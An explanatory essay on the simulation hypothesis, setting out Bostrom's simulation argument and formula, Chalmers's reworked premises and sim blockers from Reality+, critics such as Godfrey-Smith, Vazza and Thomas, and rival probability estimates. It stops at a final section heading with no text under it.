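# David Chalmers on whether we live in a simulation: Reality+ and Nick Bostrom's simulation argument

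## The simulation hypothesis and Bostrom's argument

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation and always have been. The worry behind it is much older than computers. In 1641 René Descartes asked how he could be sure that an evil demon was not deceiving him about the external world. Nearly two thousand years earlier, the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi dreamt that he was a butterfly, and when he woke he could not tell whether he was a butterfly dreaming that he was Zhuangzi. Science fiction writers had added computers to the idea by 1960, and the film *The Matrix* (1999) made it widely known.

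Philosophers have mostly used such stories as puzzles about knowledge, without supposing that they might well be true. But *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the journal Analysis, lists several philosophers who now treat the hypothesis as somewhat probable, and it discusses Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers first.

Chalmers teaches at New York University and is best known for formulating the "hard problem" of consciousness, which asks why brain activity comes with any experience at all. In *Reality+* (2022) he argues that we cannot know we are not in a simulation, and he puts the chance that we are at "at least 25 percent or so". Because of his standing as a philosopher, the figure drew notice well outside philosophy. The New York Times columnist Farhad Manjoo, whose *We Might Be in a Simulation. How Much Should That Worry Us?* (2022) appeared the day after the book, credited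 Chalmers with producing a "hardcore simulationist". A hostile review in the magazine Current Affairs, *Unfortunately We Are Not Living in a “Simulation”* (2022), called the idea a dangerous new religious belief and a pretext for giving up on the physical world. Philosophers responded in a journal symposium, and Chalmers replied to them in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*.

In his *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers states the book's three theses: objects and events in virtual reality are real and not illusory, we cannot know that we are not living in a virtual reality, and we can live a meaningful life in virtual reality. Taken alone, the second thesis seems to lead directly to global skepticism, the view that we can know nothing about the external world. Chalmers uses the first thesis to block that conclusion.

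### What the hypothesis says

Bostrom states the simulation hypothesis as "We are living in a computer simulation." Chalmers's version says that we are, and always have been, in an artificially designed computer simulation of a world. Chalmers considers the two consistent and thinks his only spells out two conditions that people already have in mind. The simulation must be lifelong, or at least go back as far as we can remember, so a person who entered one yesterday does not count. It must also have a designer, so a program that appeared at random would not make the hypothesis true.

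A person is "in" a simulation, in this sense, if their sensory inputs come from it and their actions affect it, wherever their body is. At the start of *The Matrix*, Neo's biological body is lying in a pod, and the computer that generates his city is somewhere else. He is still in the simulation, because everything he sees comes from it and everything he does affects it. He leaves it when he wakes in the pod, although his brain was biological all along.

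Chalmers calls anyone in a simulation a sim, and anyone outside one a nonsim. A biosim is a biological being connected to a simulation from outside, like Neo in *The Matrix*. A pure sim is a being whose brain is part of the simulation, like the program Agent Smith in the same film. A simulated world can contain both kinds, as the Matrix does. The simulation hypothesis covers all these arrangements, so a reader who finds it absurd that a program could be conscious can still take the hypothesis seriously by imagining being a biosim.

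There could be far more pure simulations than biosims, because every biosim needs a living brain that someone has to connect to it. In Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?* (2022), an excerpt from the book, Chalmers remarks that the supply of brains is limited, whereas pure simulations need only the right program and a machine to run it. He also separates global simulations, which model a whole universe in detail, from local ones, which model only a part, such as the Earth or a city. Local simulations take far less computing power, but their designers have to decide what happens at the edges. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulators have built only Southern California, and a man who tries to drive to Nevada finds the mountains dissolving into thin green lines. A good local simulation would fill in the missing scenery as people went looking for it.

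Chalmers's interest in all this began with an essay for the official *Matrix* website. There Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, spoke of the "Matrix Hypothesis", a name he later gave up for Bostrom's. The usual view was that if Neo has always been in the Matrix, then nearly everything he believes is false. Chalmers had thought so too, and now argued the opposite. To accept the Matrix Hypothesis, he reasoned, is to accept three claims about what lies beneath ordinary reality:

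- Physical processes are at bottom computational.
- Beings outside our space and time created the physical world.
- Our minds lie outside that world and interact with it.

Any of these three claims might be false, but none of them, if true, would mean that ordinary objects don't exist. People who learned quantum mechanics still believed in chairs, but concluded that chairs were made of something stranger than they had thought. Someone who learns that chairs are made of bits should also still believe in them. So on Chalmers's account, the hypothesis concerns the underlying nature of things and leaves most everyday beliefs true. The third claim fits biosims such as Neo better than pure sims, whose minds are part of the computation, and in *Reality+* Chalmers builds the main argument on the other two.

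In that essay he also said the Matrix Hypothesis was worth taking seriously because there might be vast numbers of simulated worlds and only one unsimulated one. He credited this idea to Bostrom.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, published "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" in the Philosophical Quarterly in 2003, the same year as Chalmers's essay. He had worked on how to reason about one's own place in the world and on the long-run limits of technology, two subjects rarely studied together. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) recalls that he spent a couple of years describing a rough version of the argument to colleagues during conference coffee breaks, and that they were mildly interested. He then saw how to make it rigorous while walking to the gym.

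One of the argument's two assumptions is substrate-independence, the idea that a conscious mind can run on a computer as well as on a biological brain. On this view, experience depends on the computational structure that a brain implements, and silicon could implement the same structure. In *The Simulation Argument*, a popular version for the Times Higher Education Supplement, Bostrom (2003) describes the assumption as widely though not universally accepted and takes it for granted. He needs it because his argument concerns pure sims. He dismisses as ridiculous the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which human brains are kept in tanks to generate power.

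The other assumption is that an advanced civilization would have computing power to spare. Bostrom calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has developed the technologies we can already see are physically possible, including powerful simulation technology. Such a civilization might run ancestor simulations, which simulate its forebears in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. He estimates that, using the resources of a single planet, it could simulate the entire mental history of humankind with less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. Instead of tracking every atom, the simulators would need to simulate only the brains and enough of the surroundings to seem real to whoever was looking. Video games similarly draw only what the player can see.

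From here the argument is a matter of counting. In the notation of the 2003 paper, which Chalmers sets out in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, the formula is:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our technological level that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations with an interest in running ancestor simulations.
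- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

The product f_P f_I N_I is the average number of simulated histories per civilization, counting the civilizations that die out or never bother. The 1 is the single history that each civilization lives through for real. So the formula divides simulated histories by all histories. (Chalmers disputes several details of it, though he is broadly sympathetic.)

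Suppose, for illustration, that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.01), that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that each interested civilization runs a million of them (N_I = 1,000,000). The product of these numbers is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99 percent. Almost everyone is then a sim, even though only one civilization in ten thousand runs simulations. If instead only one posthuman civilization in a million is interested (f_I = 0.000001) and the other numbers stay the same, the product drops to 0.01 and f_sim to about 1 percent.

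That looks like an easy escape, until one asks how large N_I could be. Raise it to a trillion, with interest still at one in a million, and the simulated fraction is back above 99.9 percent. On Bostrom's estimate of planetary computing power, a trillion runs of human history would take one planet's computers less than twelve days. Whatever small values a person picks for f_P and f_I, a large enough N_I will swamp them, so to keep f_sim low one of those two fractions has to be extraordinarily close to zero. This is where the conclusion comes from. According to Bostrom, at least one of three propositions is true:

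1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The formula gives the fraction of observers who are sims, but the third proposition is about us, so Bostrom needs an indifference principle to connect them. If I know what fraction of the beings with experiences like mine are sims, and I have no other evidence about whether I am one, then my credence that I am a sim should equal that fraction. He defends the principle by imagining that everyone bets on whether they are a sim. If sims vastly outnumber nonsims and everyone bets "nonsim", nearly everyone is wrong.

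The formula also contained a mistake, which went unnoticed for several years. In its original form, the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and the mathematician Kulczycki (2011) showed that this step fails if civilizations that run simulations have had much smaller populations than those that never do. For example, if one civilization dies out after a trillion lives, and another becomes posthuman after only ten billion and simulates its history ten times, the formula gives the share of people who are simulated as 83 percent, when the true share is 9 percent. Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent repairs. The first adds the assumption that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor; they show that a limit of one million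 is enough. The second compares only people at our own stage of history, soon after the first fast computer processors, so that the populations of earlier and later periods no longer affect the count. A later manuscript, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, reports errors in both repairs and fixes them, but describes the corrected arguments as much less impressive than they had seemed.

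### An argument for a disjunction

Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: civilizations like ours nearly always perish before they can simulate people like us, they nearly always lose interest in doing so, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Readers often take him to have argued for the third, but he has said from the start that the argument does not settle which is true. A person can accept every step of it and still reject the simulation hypothesis if they believe one of the first two.

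If almost all civilizations perish, our own prospects are presumably poor. If they lose interest in running simulations, the loss of interest has to be nearly universal among individuals as well as civilizations, because, as Bostrom points out, a few wealthy enthusiasts could run simulations on their own if they were free to do so. A person cannot consistently expect our descendants to run great numbers of ancestor simulations while being confident that we are not in one.

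Bostrom has been cautious about how likely each branch is. In 2003 he thought it might be reasonable to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three, which would give the simulation hypothesis a probability of about one third. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to him a figure of around 20 percent, from a 2005 paper. Bostrom now speaks only of a "substantial probability", partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. He has noticed that people who hear the argument tend to accept it and say it is obvious which branch is true, but they pick different branches. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

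New evidence could change how likely each proposition is. If we discovered a technology that destroys practically every civilization that finds it, the first proposition would become more likely and the other two less likely. The reverse would happen if our own civilization came close to technological maturity with no sign of such a danger. If we were about to switch on ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have strong evidence against the first two propositions, which would leave the third.

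Unlike Descartes, who began from doubt and looked for something that would remove it, Bostrom begins by granting that the world is roughly as science describes it, and reasons from there about what advanced civilizations could build. This invites a charge of circularity, because if we are in a simulation, our physics may describe only the simulated world, and our estimates of computing power would then seem worthless. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the third branch already holds, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is as good as it seems and the argument works as before. This reply protects the disjunction, but a simulated person would still know very little about the simulators' world beyond the fact that simulations are possible there.

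Bostrom assumes that a computer could host a conscious mind. If none ever could, then N_I is zero for the relevant kind of simulation and all three propositions can be false together. Chalmers thinks the line between Bostrom's assumptions and the alternatives he lists is fairly arbitrary, and in his own version he moves the doubts about machine consciousness and computing power into the conclusion.

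## Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers reworks Bostrom's argument into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless there are sim blockers, sims make up the majority of humanlike beings.
2. If sims are the majority, then we are probably sims too.
3. So unless there are sim blockers, we are probably sims.

A humanlike being is one with roughly the same sorts of conscious experience as ours. A sim blocker is anything that prevents humanlike sims from greatly outnumbering humanlike nonsims. Because this definition is very broad, premise 1 is hard to deny, and most of the disagreement is about whether any sim blockers exist. The arithmetic is much like Bostrom's. Chalmers reasons that even if very few civilizations create sims, those few could create far more sims than there are nonsims.

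### Humanlike beings and sim signs

Bostrom limits his argument to ancestor simulations because, he explains, the method is more solid there. He is less sure that an indifference principle applies to observers who differ greatly from one another. Chalmers drops the restriction to ancestors and also counts simulated worlds with invented histories, as long as the people in them have experiences like ours.

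Chalmers counts only humanlike beings rather than all conscious beings, because some experiences are evidence about whether one is a sim. Suppose there are a thousand sims for every nonsim, but every sim lives in a world of blocky scenery. Someone who sees a sharp, detailed landscape has no reason to think they are a sim, because no sim sees anything like it. The detail is a nonsim sign, a feature of experience that is more likely if one is not a sim, while a sim sign is a feature that is more likely if one is. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers reports a suggestion by Julian Togelius that quantum mechanics may be a sim sign. On some versions of the theory, things become determinate only when someone is conscious of them, which is what we would expect if the simulators computed only what sims were looking at. Chalmers defines humanlike beings as sharing all the major sim signs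 and nonsim signs in our own experience, so the count already allows for this evidence.

The definition also answers an objection from the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll argued that, on the usual assumptions, most observers live in impoverished universes where nobody could build many simulations. We should therefore expect to live in one, and apparently we don't, so something must be wrong with the assumptions. Chalmers replies that the simulation argument concerns beings with experiences like ours, and most of those live in rich worlds. Carroll's objection also requires that we should expect to be typical among all conscious beings. A similar argument would show that ants are not conscious, because if they were, nearly all conscious beings would be ants or something simpler, and we would expect to be one of them.

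### The sim blockers

Chalmers lists six blockers in his summary of the book, and the *Online Appendices for Reality+* add the last two in this table. Only the first two appear as alternatives in Bostrom's conclusion.

| Sim blocker | Place in Bostrom's argument |
|---|---|
| Nonsims will die before creating sims | Bostrom's first proposition |
| Nonsims will choose not to create sims | Bostrom's second proposition |
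| Intelligent sims are impossible | Neither listed nor explicitly assumed away |
| Conscious sims are impossible | Assumed away (substrate-independence) |
| Sims take too much computer power | Assumed away |
| Simulators will avoid creating conscious sims | Neither listed nor explicitly assumed away |
| More nonsims than sims will be created | Missing from the formula |
| We are alone | A special case of the first two |

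"We are alone" means that we are the only humanlike nonsims and that we happen never to create humanlike sims. Chalmers mentions this possibility separately because it requires only one civilization to die out or lose interest, whereas Bostrom's two propositions require nearly every civilization to do so.

The blocker about nonsims outnumbering sims comes out of Chalmers's objections to Bostrom's formula. The formula assumes that the only beings with human-type experiences are the people who live before their civilization becomes posthuman, and the simulated copies of them. Chalmers finds several faults with that, and thinks most of them do little harm:

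- People in the distant past, or some way into our future, may have experiences quite unlike ours.
- Many simulations may be local, with far fewer people in them than a whole human history.
- Simulations that are not of anyone's ancestors may also contain people like us.
- If there are infinitely many people, the fraction who are sims is undefined.

Chalmers estimates that the first two faults change the figures by only a couple of orders of magnitude. Suppose one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a million of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilization runs a trillion. There would then be 10,000 simulated histories for every real one. Even if each simulation held only a hundredth as many people as a real history, there would be a hundred sims for every nonsim, so 99 percent of people would be sims. Counting simulations of non-ancestors only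 raises that percentage. For infinite populations, Bostrom proposes drawing a sphere around a point in the unsimulated world and finding the value that the fraction of sims inside it approaches as the sphere grows.

Two other omissions are more serious because they concern nonsims. Posthumans might re-enact human history with biological people on terraformed planets, and the unsimulated world might contain robots whose experiences are like ours. If there were enough of either, most humanlike beings would be nonsims even if there were many simulations. Chalmers thinks one can reasonably argue from physical resources that sims would outnumber nonsims, presumably because a simulated person needs less matter than a settled planet does. But this is a further assumption, and he adds its denial to the list.

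### What the premises support

Chalmers also finds a mistake in the form of Bostrom's conclusion. In Chalmers's terms, Bostrom shows that either there are sim blockers or most humanlike beings are sims, and that if most are sims, we should be confident that we are sims. Bostrom concludes that either there are sim blockers or we should be confident that we are sims. This doesn't follow, because how confident we should be depends on what we know about sim blockers, and there could be none without our knowing it.

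Suppose my credence that there are blockers is 0.7, and my credence that we are sims if there are none is 0.95. Then my credence that either there are blockers or we are sims should be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985. My credence that we are sims could be as low as 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. If there are in fact no blockers, both parts of Bostrom's disjunction are false, because nothing blocks sims and yet I should not be confident that we are sims.

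So the premises support high confidence in the claim "there are blockers or we are sims", without requiring high confidence in either half. Chalmers prefers to conclude that we should be highly confident that one of three things is true: we are sims, humanlike sims are impossible, or humanlike sims are possible but few humanlike nonsims will create them.

### From most beings to us

Premise 2, like Bostrom's third proposition, needs an indifference principle. Chalmers states his for "me-like" beings, whose experiences are exactly the same as mine. With Cr for my credence and f for the fraction of me-like beings who are sims, it reads:

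Cr(sim | f = x) = x

If I don't know what fraction of these beings are sims, my credence that I am one should equal the expected value of that fraction. For example, if I think there is a 50 percent chance that none of them are sims and a 50 percent chance that 90 percent are, my credence should be 45 percent.

The premise is about humanlike beings, who are only roughly like me, so Chalmers has to connect them to me-like beings. He argues that if sims were more common among humanlike beings than among me-like ones, something in my experience would have to be a nonsim sign, and the definition of "humanlike" already accounts for such signs. Strictly, this works only if the definition covers every sign, however faint, and Chalmers elsewhere says only that it covers the major ones. The difference matters little unless many faint signs add up.

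The indifference principle is controversial. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr. Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. The Earth's defenders create ten exact duplicates of him, who all have the same experiences he does, and tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. By the principle, Dr. Evil should think it ten times more likely that he is a duplicate than that he is the original, so he should not press the button. Elga accepts this conclusion, but many philosophers think the original has reason to believe he is the original, and if they are right, the principle is false.

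Chalmers is sympathetic to Elga's view but relies on a weaker principle, that I should be indifferent among me-like beings unless there is some special reason to favor some of them. An opponent then has to supply such a reason. One proposal is that nonsims have better evidence, because they see real tables and sims do not. Chalmers answers this as part of his case about knowledge. Another proposal is that we might live early, before anyone has made simulations. The podcaster Joe Rogan pressed this on Bostrom at length as a "fourth option". Bostrom replies that neither sims nor nonsims can tell which generation they are in, so if everyone guessed "early", almost everyone would be wrong.

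A more troublesome reason is that we know we are not the sims we create, since we can't have created ourselves. If I have just created a trillion sims, their existence has no bearing on whether I am a sim. Bostrom rejects this when the sims are perfect copies of me. Each of them would also seem to remember creating a trillion sims, and he thinks I should then conclude that I am probably one of the copies. This reasoning is the same as Elga's and just as controversial. It also doesn't obviously apply if the sims are different from me, as most presumably would be, because if I remember creating sims and none of them does, I can tell that I am not one of them.

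Some cases are difficult even here. Suppose I press a red button and create a trillion sims who each experience pressing a green one. I know I am not one of those sims. But I may be one of a trillion sims who experience pressing a red button, created by someone who pressed a green one, and I have little reason to think that nonsims prefer red.

Chalmers avoids the objection by restricting both premises to "exogenous humanlike beings", meaning humanlike beings that are not sims created by us, either directly or through sims we have created. This excludes the trillion sims I created. The change makes the argument safer, but it also makes premise 1 harder to support, because other civilizations must now create enough sims. If we are the only humanlike nonsims, there are no other civilizations to do so, and "We are alone" therefore becomes a more important blocker in this version.

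### Evidence from inside a possible simulation

Our evidence that civilizations could create huge numbers of sims comes from our own universe. The physicist Max Tegmark objected that if we are in a simulation, the relevant computing resources are those of the universe running it, not our own, and we know essentially nothing about that universe's resources.

Chalmers thinks Tegmark may be right about the "first-person" form of the argument: we will create many sims, so most humanlike beings will be sims, so we are probably sims ourselves. But if we know we are not the sims we create, it is unclear why creating them should be evidence about our own origins, unless we accept the Bostrom-Elga reasoning. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, also rejects the common view that finding many simulations being run must make it more likely that we are in one, but argues on other grounds that we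 are much more likely to be in a simulation than not.

Chalmers relies on an "impersonal" argument instead. It starts from the claim that human-level intelligences in general will have the capacity to create sims, and will create them if they choose to. Our universe is evidence for that claim, and Chalmers thinks the evidence also applies to any world that contains ours. If our world can support simulations, so can the outer world, because its computer would indirectly run every simulation we run.

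This seems right if our world has the computing capacity it appears to have, but a simulated world might not. Bostrom himself suggests that simulators might limit how much computing power simulated civilizations use, or end a simulation when its civilizations start to use too much, so that most simulated civilizations never run simulations of their own. Fabien Besnard in 2004 and Jonathan Birch in 2013 objected more generally that the argument is circular, because a simulated person's evidence about computing power may be unreliable.

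Bostrom replied that if we are in a simulation, his third proposition is true anyway. Chalmers turns this point into a dilemma in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. If our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably in a simulation, because that is the most likely way for it to mislead us so badly. If the evidence is not badly misleading, the original argument applies and we are still probably in a simulation. As he states it, the dilemma proves too much, because the original argument shows that we are probably sims only if there are no blockers. The evidence could also mislead us in more ordinary ways, such as through an unforeseen engineering obstacle. Chalmers still keeps "Sims take too much computer power" on his list, and he grants that the simulation argument can easily become an argument for doubting certain kinds of scientific knowledge.

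Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thinks the doubt spreads much further. He compares the simulation case to that of Boltzmann brains, short-lived brains with false memories that some physical theories predict will form by chance in an infinite universe. These theories seem to imply that most brains like mine are Boltzmann brains. Chalmers follows Carroll in calling the belief that I am one "cognitively unstable", because if I accept it, I should reject the observations that led me to the physics, and with them my reason for accepting the belief. Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* that suspecting I am in a simulation raises the same difficulty. Simulators could have made up my memories, as the aliens do every night in the film *Dark City*. I would then have to give up whatever I had based my guesses about simulators and their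 motives on.

Chalmers denies that the cases are alike. He holds that the objects in a simulation are real and most of our beliefs about them are true, so someone who suspects they are in one can keep trusting their memory and their science. He adds that if simulators tamper with our minds, we should worry about the tampering itself, which could happen without a simulation. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts that a person can keep trusting their memory, but asks what reason they would have to do so if they think hidden agents with unknown motives control it.

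According to simulation realism, our beliefs would be mostly true in a simulation that runs faithfully, but this doesn't answer Godfrey-Smith's question of why we should expect a faithful one. He doesn't claim that the simulation hypothesis refutes itself, though, and he rejects Carroll's last step, which takes us back to our ordinary confidence. He thinks that if we seriously doubt our memories, we can't reason any further. We would then have no way to estimate the probability that we are sims, which is different from showing that it is low.

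### The cost of simulating a world

Two papers from 2025 address whether one universe could simulate another. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can capture, so no computer could simulate our universe. Even if that is correct, it rules out only a complete simulation, because a program could leave those truths out and still give people experiences like ours.

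David Wolpert starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that a computer program could in principle reproduce any physical process we can observe. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), he proves that if some universe can simulate ours accurately, nothing prevents ours from simulating that universe in return. Simulations within simulations also need not get weaker at each level, though many people had supposed they must. This removes one argument that a chain of simulations must end, but leaves open how much computing a simulation would need.

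For that, the most detailed recent work is by an astrophysicist in Bologna. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, used a limit from black hole physics to find the most information that a region of space can contain. He then multiplied by the least energy that a computer must give off to erase one bit, k_B T log 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. He considered three cases:

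- **The visible universe in full detail** would need about 3.5 × 10^124 bits. Storing them would take some 10^30 times more energy than the visible universe contains.
- **The Earth in full detail** would need about 10^75 bits. Storing them would take as much energy as converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy, and every further step of the simulation would cost about the same again.
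- **The Earth in low resolution** would need about 1.65 × 10^51 bits, and storing them would take only what the Sun gives off in two minutes.

In the third case, Vazza based the resolution on the most energetic neutrinos that detectors have recorded passing through the Earth. Storing the data at this resolution is feasible, but running the simulation would take too long. Even a black hole working as the fastest possible computer would need at least 4.2 × 10^13 seconds, more than a million years, to simulate one second in time steps short enough to follow those neutrinos.

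That last figure depends heavily on the length of the steps. Vazza also tried steps of 10^-20 seconds, roughly the shortest time anyone has measured in a laboratory, and the time needed to compute a simulated second dropped to between 40 seconds and three hours. He still counted this as a failure, because running the simulation in real time would take about as much power as a quasar. But sims would not notice if their world ran slowly. Slow simulations are a problem for premise 1 only because a civilization could run fewer of them.

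The estimates also assume that the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours. When Vazza randomly varied the constants of physics in a million imaginary universes, he found combinations that would make the low-resolution Earth feasible, though they differ from ours by orders of magnitude. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* he accepts that if the laws themselves are different, the question cannot be tested. Tegmark's point was originally an objection to the simulation argument, but here it is a defence of the simulation hypothesis against Vazza.

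In his 2003 paper, Bostrom called a quantum-level simulation of the whole universe obviously infeasible, so his simulators fill in only what people would notice. He never proposed simulating the Earth's interior. Edge and Brown (2026) made this reply in a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, and in their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* they complain that critics have made the same mistake for twenty years. Vazza had anticipated the reply. He accepts that physics puts no obvious limit on simulating one person's brain activity, but argues that many people sharing a consistent world would soon require a model of the whole planet, at least once they started doing experiments. Edge and Brown answer that he asserts this without showing it.

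Chalmers's discussion of shortcuts suggests that each side is partly right. If a bowl of ice melts with nobody watching, the simulators can calculate the water's temperature a day later. Simplifying a hurricane is riskier, because it leaves traces on everything around it, and someone who analyzed them closely enough could find signs of a simplified model. So the computing-power blocker still applies, but its strength depends on how much detail such traces require, which Vazza's figures do not measure. Bostrom suggests that simulators who get something wrong could edit the brains of anyone who noticed, or go back to an earlier point and run the simulation again. Running it again uses more computing power. Editing brains might use less, but then Godfrey-Smith would be right to distrust his memory.

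## How likely it is, and whether we can know

The simulation argument gives no probability by itself, because it leaves open whether there are any sim blockers. Chalmers reaches his estimate of "at least 25 percent or so" by sorting the blockers into two groups. Some would make conscious humanlike sims impossible, for instance because no computer can reproduce our physics or our consciousness, and the others would leave such sims possible but rare. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), an interview from the week of the book's publication, he says he thinks it at least 50 percent likely that conscious humanlike sims are possible. If they are, he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that many will exist, since this only requires some civilizations to eventually create a great many. Multiplying the two gives at least a 25 percent chance that both conditions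 hold, in which case we are probably sims.

Chalmers says he assumes the two conditions are roughly independent, but he doesn't need to. His second figure is already the chance of many sims given that sims are possible, so multiplying is correct either way. The product depends more on how many obstacles the second condition faces. Civilizations might die out, lose interest, object on ethical grounds or run short of computing power. With five independent obstacles, each only 20 percent likely, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, and the product would drop to about 16 percent.

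He calls the estimate "extremely speculative", and he has not always given the same one. FARSIGHT's *On Consciousness in Silicon Systems*, an undated interview from after the book, quotes him putting the probability at 10 percent, without explaining the lower figure. In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he won't call the hypothesis "necessarily likely" and says it is hard to put a probability on it. His 2024 replies to critics contain no new estimate of his own. A modest change would lower his estimate from 25 percent to 10, if he kept the 50 percent for possibility and reduced the chance that many sims exist to 20 percent.

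### Rival estimates and simulators' motives

In 2005, Bostrom put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20 percent, which is close to Chalmers's figure. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, puts it much lower, at about 0.1 to 1 percent, which he considers small but high enough to worry about. Godfrey-Smith doesn't take the hypothesis seriously as a view of our actual situation.

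Much of Godfrey-Smith's doubt, in his 2023 commentary, is about why anyone would simulate whole populations in large numbers. Researchers could make do with something local and brief. Simulating them for recreation would be rather sadistic, if people in our world suffer as much as they seem to. He is not satisfied with the answer that somebody might have a reason we can't guess. The simulation argument is supposed to show that our own picture of the world, including what we know about intelligent agents, should lead us to expect that most minds like ours are simulated. Each appeal to unknown motives weakens the support for that conclusion.

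Chalmers answers that people already run simulations for science, engineering and prediction. A civilization that could easily simulate universes might vary the laws of nature to learn which kinds of universe are possible. But many of those universes would presumably contain nobody like us, so this motive is weaker support for large numbers of humanlike sims. Chalmers also points out that the conclusion of the simulation argument already allows for doubts about motives, since a choice not to create sims is one of the blockers. He thinks even Godfrey-Smith should accept a 10 percent chance that conscious humanlike sims are possible and a 10 percent chance that nonsims create many of them. Together these give 1 percent, which he considers reason enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

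In January 2025 Godfrey-Smith accepted the 10 percent estimate that such a simulation is possible, but rejected the estimate that someone would create one. He argued that someone would have to create many billions of people, in enough detail to include all their hot showers and skateboard crashes, and that the harder this is, the stronger the motive has to be. He called it extremely unlikely: "Not 10% or 1% unlikely." If he means less than 1 percent, the combined probability is below 0.1 percent. But he offers no argument that would cover every civilization that might ever exist, and Chalmers needs only a few of them to be interested in creating simulations.

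Godfrey-Smith also thinks 25 percent is high enough to affect what people do, at least where they will never see the results. Someone with that credence might think differently about voting, wills, or paying to protect a forest they are sure they'll never visit. Chalmers told the Future of Life Institute that he mostly goes on living as before and doesn't factor the possibility in. Whether he should factor it in depends on the kind of simulation, as Godfrey-Smith recognizes. The forest would exist in a simulation of the whole Earth but not in a simulation of only one city.

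### A reason not to simulate

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that simulators have a positive reason not to create simulations. Harris, its author, develops Preston Greene's idea about the risk of termination. Sims could build simulations whose inhabitants could build more, and all of them would ultimately run on the same computers in the unsimulated world. Those computers are finite, so at some point one more simulation will overload them. Beings in the unsimulated world would lose little if that happened, but the sims might all cease to exist.

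A civilization that doesn't know whether it is simulated therefore has a self-interested reason not to simulate conscious beings. Even if any computers running it can handle the simulation it creates, the beings in that simulation may build another that overloads those computers. Its simulators, if it has any, may also shut it down before that happens, to protect themselves. Harris expects civilizations to act on this because each can reduce its own risk by abstaining, whatever the others do. Nuclear disarmament is different, since a country that disarms alone may be worse off.

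This deterrent would weaken if every civilization abstained, because there would then be hardly any sims, and each civilization could be confident that it wasn't simulated and had little to fear. Greene describes the decision as unstable in roughly this way. Simulators could also remove much of the danger by ending each simulation before its inhabitants had powerful computers. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* concludes only that it is premature to assign a relatively high probability to our being sims, which seems fair.

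### What the ratio of sims to nonsims rests on

Thomas finds a gap earlier in the argument. To conclude that we are probably sims, a person needs good evidence that sims greatly outnumber nonsims. According to Thomas, Bostrom never argued for this and seems to have only about one-third credence in it, which is compatible with a two-thirds credence that we are not sims. Good evidence would also be hard to get, because the ratio depends partly on how many people live in the unsimulated world, and if we are sims, we know almost nothing about that.

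Thomas's own argument uses only the ratio of sims to nonsims that we should expect if we are nonsims, because in that case our science describes the unsimulated world. Suppose that, if I am a nonsim, there is a 90 percent chance that there are no sims and a 10 percent chance that there are a hundred for every nonsim. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds that I am a sim are then at least 10 to 1, even though I thought a world full of sims was unlikely if I was a nonsim.

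This makes Chalmers's figure of 25 percent look odd. Suppose that if there are many sims, they outnumber nonsims by a thousand to one. With a 25 percent chance of many sims, the indifference principle gives Chalmers a chance of 0.25/1001, or about 0.025 percent, of being a nonsim in a world with many sims. His chance of being a nonsim in a world with few or none is about 75 percent. So if he learned for certain that he was a nonsim, he should put the odds at about 3,000 to 1 against there being many sims. Yet his reasons for expecting many seem nearly as good if we are nonsims. If he would still give many sims a 10 percent chance after learning he was a nonsim, the odds are at least 100 to 1 that he is a sim.

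Thomas doesn't defend a high expected ratio in any detail, and Godfrey-Smith would reject it. But the calculation shows how much the answer depends on which probability a person starts with. If we assign a modest probability to there being many sims, the probability that we are sims is also modest. But if we assign that same probability on the supposition that we are nonsims, it follows that we are almost certainly sims.

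Nobody can check such starting points against a sample, because we know of only one technological civilization, and as far as anyone can tell it has not yet created a humanlike sim. Philosophers still disagree about whether a sim could be conscious. People who have read one another's work and have much the same evidence give estimates ranging from 25 percent to less than 0.1 percent. These estimates are judgments, and Chalmers presents his as a "subjective credence".

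### From a serious chance to no knowledge

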